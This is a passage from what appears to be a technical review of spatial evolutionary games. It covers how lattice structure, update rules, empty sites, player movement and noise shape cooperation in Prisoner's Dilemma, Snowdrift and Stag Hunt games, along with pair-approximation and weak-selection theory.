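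Clustering has the opposite effect in Snowdrift, where the rarer strategy earns more. When cooperators gather, the defectors next to them profit most, and the cluster breaks up before it spreads far. This fits the loss of cooperation under the replicator rule. To explain the gain under imitate-the-best, we must also consider that straight borders can advance row by row under that rule.

Triangles alone are not enough, as the lattice of four-site cliques showed. Roca and colleagues also note that the players who belong to triangles must be connected throughout the network. Rewiring 1% of the links at random barely changed their maps and only made the population settle sooner. This was because the shortcuts carried cooperation to distant parts of the grid and destroyed few triangles.

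### All at once or one at a time

Nowak and May updated all players simultaneously. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that people in real societies seldom all act at the same moment. They ran Nowak and May's game with self-interaction, starting with a single defector in the middle of a 99×99 grid of cooperators. Simultaneous updating reproduced the symmetrical patterns of the original paper. When the players updated one at a time, each still copying the highest earner in its neighbourhood, defectors occupied the whole grid after about a hundred generations. They report the same outcome from any start with at least one defector.

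The payoffs explain this outcome. At T = 1.85, inside Nowak and May's chaotic range, a cooperator on a straight border earns 6, including the game against itself, and the defector facing it earns 5.55. Under synchronous updating, the whole row of defectors switches to cooperation and the border moves forward. If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.4, while the cooperators behind it earn 7. The new cooperator therefore switches back at its next turn. Defectors can still advance from corners, where they have five cooperating neighbours and earn 9.25, against 9 for an interior cooperator. Updating one player at a time therefore blocks the cooperators' main way of advancing but not the defectors'.

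Huberman and Glance also let players update one at a time using old scores, and found that longer delays led to more cooperation. This is consistent with the same mechanism, because the delay lets neighbours in a row switch before the first one's change affects the scores they see.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that spatial structure helps cooperators in a wide variety of settings. Their models included a rule under which players copied with weighted probabilities, and cooperation declined gradually as this rule moved away from imitate-the-best.

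The maps largely support the reply. Roca and colleagues repeated their simulations with asynchronous updating. Under the replicator rule, the final shares and the time taken to reach them were very similar. They found some differences under the Moran rule. Under imitate-the-best, the important differences were confined to Snowdrift games with T above 5/3 and S below about 0.3. Hauert had also found surprisingly small effects, although asynchronous updating smoothed abrupt changes and tended to reduce cooperation.

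Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this Snowdrift region, even though the model has S = 0, because each player also plays against itself. With eight neighbours, this self-interaction is equivalent to setting S = 1/9 and multiplying T by 8/9 in a game without it, so the chaotic range of T from 9/5 to 2 becomes 1.6 to 1.78. Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the case they simulated but wrong to treat it as typical. The affected region is small, but it contains much of the chaotic coexistence that made Nowak and May's model famous.

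### Where coexistence lies on the map

Under the replicator rule, nearly all games in the Stag Hunt square end with only one strategy left. The lattice mostly moves the boundary between full cooperation and full defection, so that more of the square ends in full cooperation. The average of 0.832 therefore does not mean that cooperators typically hold 83% of a grid. This is also why the lattice can have a strong effect in the Stag Hunt even though the coexistence interval around T = 1 is only about 0.12 wide.

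The interval on the S = 0 line, by contrast, is easy to miss in such a survey. With four neighbours and K = 0.4, a grid of payoffs in steps of 0.05 has only two points inside the interval, at T = 1.00 and T = 1.05. An average over a whole square hides the interval completely. The small Prisoner's Dilemma average is also consistent with an upper threshold above 1, since that threshold only requires cooperators to survive in a small corner of the square.

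The lecture slides *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation*, from 2026, include a map that shows both kinds of outcome for pairwise imitation on the square lattice with four neighbours at K = 0.25. Where a region of coexistence borders on full cooperation or full defection, the share of the losing strategy shrinks smoothly to zero, and the transition belongs to the directed percolation universality class. In the Stag Hunt region the transition is first-order, so the final state jumps between full cooperation and full defection with no mixture in between. The jump occurs where the fronts between large domains of cooperators and defectors reverse direction.

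These features determine the general shape of the coexistence region. It fills much of Snowdrift, as it does without spatial structure, and narrows to a strip about 0.13 wide or less where it crosses S = 0 around T = 1. Its two smooth boundaries have to meet below that line, because only the abrupt boundary remains deeper in the Stag Hunt. The intervals on the S = 0 line therefore cross the narrow end of a much larger region, close to where coexistence disappears.

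At lower noise, the abrupt boundary becomes less definite. According to the slides, the same Stag Hunt payoffs can then lead to either uniform state, depending on the starting pattern and chance. An average share of 0.5 at such a point on a map could therefore represent a stable mixture, or a hundred runs with half ending in full cooperation and half in full defection.

### Empty sites

All these maps assume that every site has a player. Vainstein and Arenzon (2015), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, removed players at random and mapped the games with T above 1, using four neighbours, synchronous imitate-the-best and 100×100 grids. On the full lattice, the share of cooperators changed in sharp steps wherever a payoff ranking changed. At T = 1.4, for example, raising S from 0.5 to 0.65 sharply reduced the share, even though a higher S gives exploited cooperators a better payoff. The lattice had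 more cooperators than a well-mixed population for S below about 0.24 and fewer above it.

With a tenth of the sites empty, the map changed little, though cooperation rose somewhat in part of Snowdrift. Empty sites can shield a group of cooperators from defectors who would otherwise reach it. With at least half the sites empty, cooperators survived at every pair of payoffs on the map, including in games where they die out on a full lattice. But their share fell in the games where they had already done well.

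This wider range of coexistence comes mostly from the low density of players rather than from the game. When players are sparse, they form small groups with no links between them, and a group that starts with only cooperators stays that way. As the density falls further, the share of cooperators approaches its starting value of one half at any T and S.

*If players are sparse social dilemmas are too* (Wang, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) studied lattices with empty sites under pairwise imitation. On the square lattice, the noise was 0.4 in the units used here. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was highest at an intermediate density of players on each of four lattices. For temptations near the value where cooperators normally die out, cooperation was highest slightly above the percolation threshold, the density at which connected players first form a group spanning the whole lattice. Just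 above this threshold, cooperators can spread through the population while defectors still have few routes to attack them.

The paper attributes the small gap between the best density and the threshold to defectors occupying some of the sites. Part of the gap probably exists simply because the paper quotes thresholds for removing links at random, such as 0.5 for the square lattice, while these simulations remove players. When players are removed, the square lattice's threshold is about 0.593, the figure that Vainstein and Arenzon use.

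As a check, Wang and colleagues replaced imitation with myopic updating, which, like the logit rule, involves no copying. The best intermediate density disappeared in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the gain in Snowdrift became very small. This supports their view that the effect depends on cooperation spreading by imitation.

### Moving players

If some sites are empty, players can also move. In Vainstein and Arenzon's model, each player picks a neighbouring site at random and, if it is empty, moves there with a fixed probability. The result depends heavily on whether players move before or after they copy.

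When players copy first and then move, their payoffs always come from their current neighbours. Movement breaks up small groups of cooperators and brings defectors to those that remain. Many of the mixed regions on the diluted map turn into full defection, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperators survive only at high density. At T = 1.4 and S = 0, cooperators need a density of roughly 0.59 when players rarely move. The Snowdrift game keeps much more of its coexistence and often has more cooperators at intermediate densities.

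When players move between playing and copying, they carry the payoff from their old site to a new one. A cooperator that earned 1 from a cooperating neighbour may land beside a defector that met no cooperators and earned 0, and the defector then copies the cooperator. At T = 1.4 and S = 0, if players always try to move, this leads to full cooperation at densities between about 0.18 and 0.73. Below that range defectors take over, and above it the two strategies coexist. Coexistence also shrinks here, mostly in favour of cooperators.

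Neither set of maps covers the Stag Hunt. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (Sicardi, Fort and colleagues, 2008) examined it, but only along the line T = 0.9. Players had four neighbours, followed the imitate-the-best rule and copied before they moved. Without movement, cooperators survived at all densities, partly in isolated groups. When players always tried to move, cooperators lost out at low densities if S was strongly negative, but at densities of about 0.7 and above, movement greatly increased their share, often to 100%.

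Movement thus tends to replace coexistence in the Stag Hunt with a takeover by one strategy. One reason is that it can remove the frozen defectors that imitate-the-best leaves behind. On a full lattice at T = 0.9, a lone defector earns 3.6 and stays frozen. If one neighbouring site is empty, the defector earns only 2.7, while each remaining neighbour can still earn 3 + S. The defector then copies a cooperator whenever S is above -0.3. With fixed players, only defectors next to an empty site have this lower payoff, but when players move, every defector is likely to have it eventually.

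Wang and colleagues found a similar tendency under pairwise imitation with fixed players. They followed a diagonal through the Stag Hunt square, with T = r and S = -r, and cooperators took over completely once the density exceeded the percolation threshold. For r below one half, a well-mixed population with half cooperators would do the same, so the lattice only needs to be connected enough for one strategy to reach everyone. Under myopic updating, the winner on a full lattice changed at r = 0.5, where neither strategy is risk-dominant. At that value and low densities, both strategies survived, in separate groups that each contained only one strategy.

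## The Stag Hunt region, its moving fronts and starting states

In a Stag Hunt, with T below 1 and S below 0, players do best when they match their neighbours. The rarer strategy usually earns less, so stray players disappear, and a random mixture soon sorts into domains that contain only cooperators or only defectors. Players inside a domain gain nothing by switching, and under a copying rule they can't switch, because all their neighbours play the same strategy. After that, only the borders between domains, called fronts, move, and the lattice usually ends up uniform. Which strategy wins depends on the direction the fronts move, which depends on how players revise their strategies.

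### A magnet in a field

The logit rule, under which players compare their own two moves instead of copying, gives the simplest answer. Szabó and Hódsági (2016), in *The role of mixed strategies in spatial evolutionary games*, assign every pair of neighbours a number called its potential:

| Pair of neighbours | Potential |
|---|---|
| Two defectors | 0 |
| One of each | S |
| Two cooperators | 1 + S - T |

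When a player switches strategy, the sum of these numbers over the whole lattice changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For example, when a defector beside a cooperator switches to cooperation, its payoff from that neighbor goes from T to 1 and the pair's potential goes from S to 1 + S - T, so both change by 1 - T.

Under the logit rule, the long-run probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(U/K), where U is the pattern's total potential and K is the noise. At low noise, the lattice therefore spends nearly all its time close to the pattern with the highest U. In the Stag Hunt, this pattern is all-cooperate if S > T - 1 and all-defect if S < T - 1, so the risk-dominant strategy wins.

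This system is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down, neighbouring atoms tend to align, and a magnetic field favours one direction. Cooperation and defection correspond to the two directions, and 1 + S - T corresponds to the field. Szabó and Hódsági also added a third strategy that chooses between the two moves at random with fixed probabilities. This strategy never has the highest potential, so adding it does not move the border.

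*Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó, 2013) explains that under a rule of this kind, a front moves mostly at its steps, where a player has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. Such a player earns 2 + 2S by cooperating and 2T by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when 1 + S exceeds T. This is also the condition for cooperation to be risk dominant, because the player faces an even mixture of the two moves.

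With S = -0.4 and T = 0.4, for instance, a player at a step earns 1.2 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, so cooperators advance there. A straight front has no steps. Each defector along it has only one cooperating neighbour, and switching would lower its payoff from 0.4 to -0.2. The first switch in each new row therefore has to be a mistake caused by noise. The defectors on either side of the new cooperator are then at steps and gain by switching too.

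The paper tests this argument on a richer model, in which players can also become "fraternal" and value each game as if the two players shared the total equally. In the Stag Hunt, each domain then contains equal numbers of egoists and fraternal players. When averaged over the two kinds, the payoffs at a step balance at S = T - 2 instead of S = T - 1. This prediction agreed with the simulations for T below 0.

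### Why a small island can shrink

The favoured strategy doesn't always spread from a small foothold. Take S = -0.8 and T = 0, where cooperation is risk-dominant, and a square island of cooperators in a sea of defectors. The first player to start a new row on one side of the island loses 1.4 by cooperating. Each further player in the row gains 0.4. The row therefore raises the total potential only if it contains at least five players. On a smaller island, a new row costs more than it brings in, so rows tend to disappear faster than they form, and the island shrinks. For other payoffs, a row has to be longer than

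1/2 - S/(1 + S - T)

players. This length grows without limit as the payoffs approach the border S = T - 1.

A lattice full of defectors can therefore stay that way for a long time even though all-cooperate has the higher potential. Szabó and Hódsági observed this at S = -0.8 and T = 0, where defectors persisted at low noise and only isolated cooperators appeared among them. They compare this to a permanent magnet, which can keep its direction in an opposing field. Physicists call such a state metastable. It lasts until a large enough island of cooperators forms by chance, which takes much longer as the noise falls.

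### Fronts under pairwise imitation

A player who copies a neighbour doesn't ask what the move would earn in its own position. It looks at what the neighbour earned, and that depends partly on who the neighbour's neighbours are. Szabó, Varga and Szabó (2016), in *Anisotropic invasion and its consequences in two-strategy evolutionary games*, separated these effects by building the payoffs from three parts:

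| A player's payoff | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 + ε + δ | -1 + ε - δ |
| Strategy 2 | -1 - ε + δ | 1 - ε - δ |

The ±1 terms form a pure coordination game, with a payoff of 1 for a match and -1 for a mismatch. ε rewards a player for choosing strategy 1, and δ rewards a player when its opponent chooses strategy 1, whatever the player itself chooses.

Under the logit rule, ε acts as the magnetic field and δ has no effect, because a player gets the same δ whichever move it makes. Under imitation, δ matters because players surrounded by strategy 1 get higher payoffs. Strategies cluster, so most of these players use strategy 1 themselves, and their neighbours copy them.

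For δ > 0 and δ + ε > 0, strategy 1 is cooperation, because two players who both use it earn more than two who both use strategy 2. Rescaling to R = 1 and P = 0 gives

T = (δ - 1)/(δ + ε) and S = (ε - 1)/(δ + ε).

Cooperation is risk-dominant when ε is positive.

The simulations for measuring front speed used a lattice of 1,000 × 1,000 sites, divided into four parallel strips that alternated between the two strategies. The borders between strips were level in some runs and tilted by 45 degrees in others. The speed was calculated from the rate at which the share of strategy 2 changed, excluding the first steps, before the fronts moved steadily, and the times when fronts collided. The results are averages over 100 runs. With δ = 0.5 and noise K = 0.3, the level fronts stopped at ε = -0.118 and the tilted fronts at ε = -0.0221.

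| ε (δ = 0.5) | T | S | Unstable share when well mixed | Fronts at K = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1.00 | -2.00 | 0.500 | cooperators advance on both |
| -0.0221 | -1.05 | -2.14 | 0.511 | tilted fronts stop |
| -0.03 | -1.06 | -2.19 | 0.515 | cooperators advance on level fronts, defectors on tilted ones |
| -0.118 | -1.31 | -2.93 | 0.559 | level fronts stop |

Defection is risk-dominant at every negative ε. Yet cooperators advance along both kinds of front between ε = -0.0221 and 0, and they keep advancing along level fronts down to -0.118. Under the logit rule, defectors would win throughout this range. Imitation therefore favours the strategy with the better joint outcome, but only modestly, as the last well-mixed threshold in the table is 0.559, only slightly above one half.

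A count of neighbours explains why direction matters. At ε = -0.03, in the units of the matrix:

- On a level front, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.88. The defector facing it has one and earns 1.12.
- On a tilted front, every border player has two neighbours of each kind. Cooperators earn -0.12 and defectors 0.12.

By these comparisons, if fronts stayed straight, level ones would stop at ε = -0.25 and tilted ones at ε = 0. Both measured values lie between these two because real fronts don't stay straight. When a defector on a level front switches, it starts a new row, and the players at the ends of that row have two neighbours of each kind, as on a tilted front. Tilted fronts also develop short level stretches.

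### When islands of both kinds shrink

Between the two stopping points, level and tilted fronts favour opposite strategies, and no island can survive. Szabó and colleagues showed this at ε = -0.03 by placing a circular island with a radius of 100 sites on a lattice 400 sites wide, once with cooperators inside and once with defectors. Each island turned into a square and then shrank.

The two squares have different orientations. On an island of defectors, the tilted stretches of the boundary move outwards until only corners remain between the horizontal and vertical sides, which then retreat. On an island of cooperators, the horizontal and vertical stretches move outwards until they vanish, leaving a diamond whose tilted sides retreat. In an ordinary Ising magnet in a field, by contrast, a large enough island of the favoured direction grows.

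A pattern of two strategies on a large lattice generally has one connected domain that spans the whole system. This domain contains islands of the other strategy, which may themselves contain smaller islands. If all islands shrink, the strategy that spans the lattice survives and the other dies out. Once the domains have formed, the strategy that holds more than half the sites spans the lattice, as percolation theory predicts for such patterns.

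The result therefore depends on the starting state even on an arbitrarily large lattice. In runs from random starts at ε = -0.03, cooperators took over if their initial share was above 0.536 ± 0.003, and defectors took over if it was below.

The dividing share isn't exactly one half because the shares change before domains form. Szabó and colleagues attribute the shift to an early fall in cooperation. The well-mixed equations also predict a fall when the starting share is one half. But their threshold at these payoffs is 0.515, so they predict that cooperation will rise from a starting share of 0.53, whereas the lattice runs that started there ended in full defection.

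Players on a lattice compare themselves with someone they have just played, which the well-mixed equations leave out. When a cooperator and a defector compare themselves, each has therefore played at least one opponent of the other type. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* works out the consequence for a well-mixed Stag Hunt in which a hare is worth *a* and a shared stag is worth 1. Without this overlap, cooperators spread if their share of the population exceeds *a*. If each player's *k* partners always include the competitor, the threshold rises to *ka*/(*k* - 1), which is a third higher for four partners.

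The copying formula gives a similar result for the lattice at ε = -0.03, where the share of cooperators in a random pattern falls at first if it starts below about 0.59. A start of 0.536 is therefore consistent with an early drop to about one half, after which the moving fronts drive the change.

The dividing line is less sharp on small lattices. When the initial share of cooperators was 0.54, just above the line, either strategy could die out on lattices 100 to 400 sites wide, but the chance that cooperators would die out fell towards zero as the lattice grew. Extinction took less time when defectors died out than when cooperators did. The paper links this to faster tilted fronts, but its own measurements suggest that the tilted fronts are slower than the level ones. At ε = -0.03 the tilted fronts are close to the point where they stop, and the fronts that close in on islands of defectors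 are the level ones.

Noise reduces the difference between directions. At K = 3, with the same payoffs, fronts became irregular, and a large island of cooperators grew while an island of defectors shrank. In maps at K = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the range of ε in which fronts moved in opposite directions was widest at the lowest noise. The dependence on direction also appeared with eight neighbours, where the shrinking squares had the opposite orientations, and on the triangular lattice, where the islands became hexagons.

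### How far the result reaches

Most simulated maps cover the square where T is between 0 and 1 and S is between -1 and 0, and these payoffs lie well outside it. At ε = -0.0221, T is about -1.05 and S about -2.14. A negative T means that a defector does worse against a cooperator than against another defector. Ordinary stag hunts can also have a negative T. For example, the harsher hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 4 and 0, in which hunting hares is safer, rescales to T = -1 and S = -4.

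Inside the usual square, a cooperator on a level front earns 3 + S, always more than the T earned by the defector facing it, while on a tilted front the two still earn equal payoffs at S = T - 1. The same conflict between directions can therefore arise wherever defection is risk-dominant, though counting payoffs isn't enough to determine how wide the affected region is. This conflict may explain why *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* reports that runs at low noise can end in either uniform state.

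Aydogmus reports that under imitate-the-best, when 20% of players cooperate at the start, the line S = T - 1 also marks where small disturbances begin to grow in the Stag Hunt. Aydogmus interprets this as the point where domains of cooperators stop expanding and start to contract.

The imitate-the-best rule doesn't support the second half of this interpretation. Under this rule, cooperators on a level front advance throughout the usual square. On a tilted front, defectors switch only if 2 + 2S exceeds 2T. But every cooperator on that front touches an interior cooperator earning 4, which is more than any defector can earn when T is below 1. When 2 + 2S is less than 2T, tilted fronts therefore stand still instead of retreating. At T = 0.7 and S = -0.5, where defection is risk-dominant, even a 2×2 block of cooperators grows, because its members earn 1 each and the defectors around it earn 0.7.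 This helps explain why cooperators win almost the whole square under this rule.

### Where coexistence gives way to a jump

Szabó and colleagues found no lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors anywhere on their map, but on the S = 0 line both strategies survive in an interval that begins below T = 1. Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) report in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* that this interval runs from T = 0.942 to T = 1.074 at K = 0.25.

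The two findings are compatible because the games differ greatly in how much they reward matching. With R = 1 and P = 0, the strength of the coordination part is

(1 - S - T)/4.

The 2016 matrix fixes this strength at 1 in its own units, and the noise in the strip experiment was 0.3 times the strength. At T = 0.95 and S = 0, the strength is only 0.0125, so a noise of 0.25 is 20 times as large. Players then gain almost nothing specifically from matching their neighbours, and small groups of defectors can keep wandering and splitting. If T rises above 1 while S stays at 0, the strength becomes negative, so players gain by differing from their neighbours.

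As S falls below 0, coordination becomes stronger and the coexistence interval has to close. In the 2010 simulations, the Stag Hunt region had an abrupt, first-order transition under all three rules tested: pairwise imitation, a myopic rule similar to the logit rule, and a rule under which two neighbours revised together to raise their combined payoff. Cooperators won a larger part of the Stag Hunt region under the third rule than under the myopic one. The paper maps the whole plane and the later lecture slides include a similar map, but neither gives the value of S at which the interval closes under imitation.

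For the myopic rule we can calculate the corresponding point exactly. The 2010 paper uses the known solution of the Ising model, in which order disappears above a critical noise. Along the border S = T - 1, where neither strategy is risk-dominant, this critical noise works out at

K_c = |S|/ln(1 + √2), or about 1.13|S|.

At K = 0.25, crossing the border therefore produces a jump only when S is below about -0.22, so the abrupt boundary ends near T = 0.78. Closer to S = 0, the share of cooperators changes smoothly. This value can't be applied directly to imitation, because the myopic rule keeps reintroducing lost strategies and its smooth region is a disordered mixture, not coexistence between two absorbing states. The myopic result still shows that the abrupt boundary can begin some distance inside the Stag Hunt quarter, and that this distance grows with noise.

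An equation from Villegas and Meloni suggests why smooth and abrupt transitions should meet near T = 1. When cooperators are rare and make up a share ρ of the population, the equation reads, without its terms for space and chance,

dρ/dt = g₁ρ + g₂ρ² - g₃ρ³.

The first coefficient has the same sign as S, so rare cooperators begin to spread when S rises above 0. If g₂ is negative, each additional cooperator slows the growth, and the share of cooperators rises smoothly from zero. If g₂ is positive, cooperators help one another to spread, and the share jumps.

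Villegas and Meloni use the equation to study three-player games. With T = 1.1 and the other payoffs they chose, the transition becomes abrupt once three-player games make up more than 1/11 of all interactions. If all games have two players, g₂ has the same sign as 1 - T when S = 0, so the smooth transition at T above 1 and the abrupt one at T below 1 join at T = 1 and S = 0, where the four games meet.

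The equation ignores correlations between neighbours, which shift these points on a lattice. The smooth coexistence found below T = 1 on the square lattice is one sign of this shift. Locating the joining point for pairwise imitation would require simulations with small negative values of S, fine steps in T and several starting shares.

Changing how players learn can also move the abrupt boundary between full cooperation and full defection. In *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas* (2018), some players copy successful neighbours and others follow a conformity rule. The Stag Hunt still ends in one of these two states, and the transition between them is still discontinuous. But the two kinds of cooperators support each other and win at some payoffs where defectors would otherwise take over.

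### How studies treat the region

The Stag Hunt has received much less attention than the neighbouring games on the map. Roca and colleagues cite 16 spatial studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, six of Snowdrift and three of the Stag Hunt, in a list they describe as incomplete. Many models exclude the Stag Hunt by restricting T to values above 1. The lecture slides introduce the payoffs with this restriction, with T between 1 and 2 and S approaching 0, although their later map covers all four games. Other studies classify games by T alone and use the name Stag Hunt for games on the S = 0 line, which have no real coordination problem.

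Even studies that require S to be negative define the Stag Hunt differently. Szabó and colleagues include every game with T below 1 and S below 0. Wang and colleagues require the order R > T > P > S, which excludes negative T and therefore both the strip experiment and the harsher hunt.

The usual square also excludes some Stag Hunts. In the version used in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018), a player who hunts hare gets a payoff of *a* whatever the other hunter does. After rescaling, *T* = 0 and *S* = -*a*/(1 - *a*), so the game lies on the square's left edge when *a* is at most one half and below the square when *a* is larger. Defection is risk-dominant only when *a* is larger than one half, so a map of the square leaves out every game of this kind in which it is.

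The starting share of cooperators matters as much as the choice of payoffs. If every run starts with half the players cooperating, the map shows one winner at each point and a single line between the winners. It can't show where the other strategy would have won from a different start, as Szabó and colleagues stress. Hauert's two starting shares, the three used by Roca and colleagues and the three used by Aydogmus are better suited to the Stag Hunt region, but shares spaced a sixth or more apart can still miss where the outcome changes, as the dividing share of 0.536 shows.

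The region labels can be misleading when payoffs change with the share of cooperators, x, as they do in Chen, Zhang and Li's *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026). At full cooperation, the payoffs are the usual R, S, T and P. At full defection, a cooperator receives what a defector usually would, and vice versa. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of these two cases. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is therefore the usual one multiplied by 2x - 1, so it changes sign when half the players cooperate.

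The paper fixes R = 3 and S = 1 and names the regions after the game at full cooperation, as it acknowledges. The names don't describe the dynamics:

| Region's name | Game at full cooperation | Game at full defection | Is all-defect stable when well mixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | no |
| Harmony | Harmony | Prisoner's Dilemma | yes |

In the region labelled "Stag Hunt", with P = 2 and T = 1, a well-mixed population that starts with less than half cooperators settles at one third cooperators. The region labelled "Harmony" has the bistability that defines a Stag Hunt, since all-cooperate and all-defect are both stable there, with one half cooperators as the threshold between them.

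Chen and colleagues also ran pairwise imitation on a 100×100 lattice with four neighbours and very low noise. In the "Stag Hunt" region, every start they tried led to full cooperation. They conclude that the lattice eliminates the all-defect absorbing state, but this can't be right as stated, because players who only copy can never leave all-defect. In this region all-defect was already unstable without a lattice. The lattice removed the stable mixture at low starting shares of cooperators, so the simulations disagree with the well-mixed theory here, although the paper says they agree. In the "Harmony" region at T = 2 and P = 0, where the game is bistable, the lattice did help cooperators. They took over from starting shares just above 10%, whereas the threshold in a well-mixed population is one half. But a front in this model changes the payoffs everywhere as it moves, so we can't infer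 from this result how fronts behave in a Stag Hunt with fixed payoffs.

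## Approximations and theorems

Simulations locate the boundaries for one rule, lattice and noise level at a time. Calculations can help explain why the boundaries lie there, and proofs can establish what happens on an infinite lattice. The well-mixed equations do neither, because they put the upper critical temptation, T_c2, at 1 for every noise level K. The simplest improvement is to track neighbouring pairs.

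### Pairs instead of single players

Pair approximation describes the population by two numbers: the share x of players who cooperate, and the share q of a cooperator's neighbours who also cooperate. Together they determine how many neighbouring pairs contain two cooperators, two defectors or one of each. Under imitation, strategies change only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, so the calculation follows such a pair:

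1. With four neighbours each, the payoffs of the two players depend on each other and on three further neighbours apiece.
2. The approximation assumes that each further neighbour's strategy depends only on the player it touches. Each of the cooperator's three other neighbours therefore cooperates with probability q, independently of the rest.
3. Averaging the copying probability over all possible surroundings gives one equation for the change in x and another for the change in q.

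On the square lattice, this method does predict coexistence, but *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* shows that it puts T_c2 much too high. As K goes to zero, the predicted threshold rises to 2, while the simulated one falls to 1.

The value T = 2 follows from the second step. When cooperators are rare, a defector beside a cooperator has no other cooperating neighbours in the approximation, so it earns T. For T between 1 and 2, the cooperator earns more if at least two of its neighbours cooperate. The two equations then settle at q ≈ 0.60, where the cooperator earns more in about 65% of mixed pairs, and cooperation spreads. Above T = 2, the cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours, which happens too rarely for cooperation to survive.

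On a square lattice, a defector in the corner beside a newly recruited cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T. Pair approximation leaves this corner out because it ignores closed loops of neighbours. But loops can't be the whole explanation, since T_c2 also falls to 1 at low noise on random graphs with hardly any short loops. The approximation also treats all border cooperators alike, although new recruits usually have one cooperating neighbour and are especially easy to convert back to defection.

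### Larger clusters

The same method works with larger blocks of sites. A 2×2 block has 16 possible patterns and a 3×3 block has 512, and the calculation follows the probability of each. It estimates the probabilities of larger patterns by overlapping these blocks, as pair approximation overlaps pairs.

On the square lattice, both block sizes reproduce the shape of the simulated curve, with T_c2 equal to 1 at very low and very high noise and a peak in between. The 3×3 blocks are more accurate, and the large differences between the two predictions suggest that patterns a few sites wide strongly affect the threshold.

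The best block depends on the lattice. On the lattice of four-site cliques, a single clique gives too high a threshold, while a pair of neighbouring cliques matches the simulations closely for K below 0.3. On the Kagome lattice, blocks of three and five sites both give the correct zero-noise threshold of 3/2. The five-site prediction fits even better on a random graph of corner-sharing triangles, because the approximation ignores loops larger than a triangle and this graph has none.

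All these approximations fail close to the critical points. The distance over which players' strategies are correlated grows without limit there, so it exceeds any fixed block. In a finite-block calculation, the share of the disappearing strategy falls in proportion to the distance from the threshold (β = 1), instead of with the directed percolation exponent of about 0.58. Larger blocks can improve the estimate of the threshold, and they narrow the range in which the exponent is wrong, but no finite block removes that range.

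### Weak selection on random graphs

Pair approximation becomes much simpler when payoffs hardly influence copying. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) studied this limit on large random graphs in which every player has k neighbours, with k at least 3. A player's fitness is 1 - w + w times its payoff, where w is close to zero.

The overall share of cooperators, x, then changes very slowly, while neighbourhoods adjust quickly through copying that barely depends on payoffs. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* attributes the resulting clusters to neutral drift, which forms them whatever the game. With four neighbours, the probability that a given neighbour cooperates is (1 + 2x)/3 for a cooperator and 2x/3 for a defector.

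These probabilities determine which strategy wins under pairwise imitation, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call pairwise comparison. A cooperator next to a defector has, on average, 1 + 2x cooperators among its other three neighbours. The defector has 2x among its other three, plus the cooperator beside it, so it also has 1 + 2x cooperating neighbours. With S = 0, defectors therefore have the advantage exactly when T exceeds 1, as in the earlier argument about high noise.

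Ohtsuki and Nowak's general result is that the graph has the same effect as a change of game in a well-mixed population. S becomes S + Δ and T becomes T - Δ, while R and P stay the same. For pairwise comparison,

Δ = (1 + S - T)/(k - 2),

which is (1 - T)/2 when k = 4 and S = 0. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(1 - T)(x + 1/2).

The outcome still switches at T = 1, without coexistence. This agrees with the simulations at large K, where both T_c1 and T_c2 return to 1. However, rare cooperators spread faster on the graph than in the well-mixed equation, which has x in place of x + 1/2.

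Two other rules give different results. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, each winning with probability proportional to its fitness. Ohtsuki and Nowak's "imitation" rule is the same as Hauert's proportional rule and differs from pairwise imitation. Under it, a player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, again with probability proportional to fitness.

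| Rule, with k = 4 and S = 0 | Δ | Both strategies survive for T between | Share of cooperators at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | (1 - T)/2 | no values | 0 |
| Imitation | (7 - 3T)/14 | 1.24 and 2.33 | 0.36 |
| Death-birth | (5 - T)/10 | 1.36 and 5 | 0.70 |

Below these ranges cooperators take over, and above them defectors do. Death-birth updating helps cooperators because the competitors for an empty site are usually not neighbours of each other, so a defector doesn't profit from the cooperator it competes with. On average, that cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. The imitation rule lies between the other two because a player's own strategy also competes with those of its neighbours.

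No update rule produces coexistence on the diagonal T = 1 + r, S = -r, where cooperators pay a cost c to provide a benefit b. Cooperators take over if b/c exceeds k under death-birth updating or k + 2 under the imitation rule. They always die out under pairwise comparison.

In the Stag Hunt, the transformation changes the share of cooperators above which cooperation takes over. For the harsher hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 4 and 0, in which hunting hares is safer, this share is 0.67 in a well-mixed population. On a random graph where each player has four neighbours, it rises to 0.83 under pairwise comparison and 0.69 under the imitation rule, but falls to 0.63 under death-birth updating. The graph can therefore make coordination on the better outcome harder or easier, depending on the update rule.

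### Small selection on lattices of three or more dimensions

Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, turned much of this picture into theorems. They concern infinite lattices of three or more dimensions, birth-death and death-birth updating, and payoffs whose influence is small. (Under birth-death updating, players reproduce in proportion to fitness and their offspring replace random neighbours. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's calculation, this rule is equivalent to pairwise comparison.)

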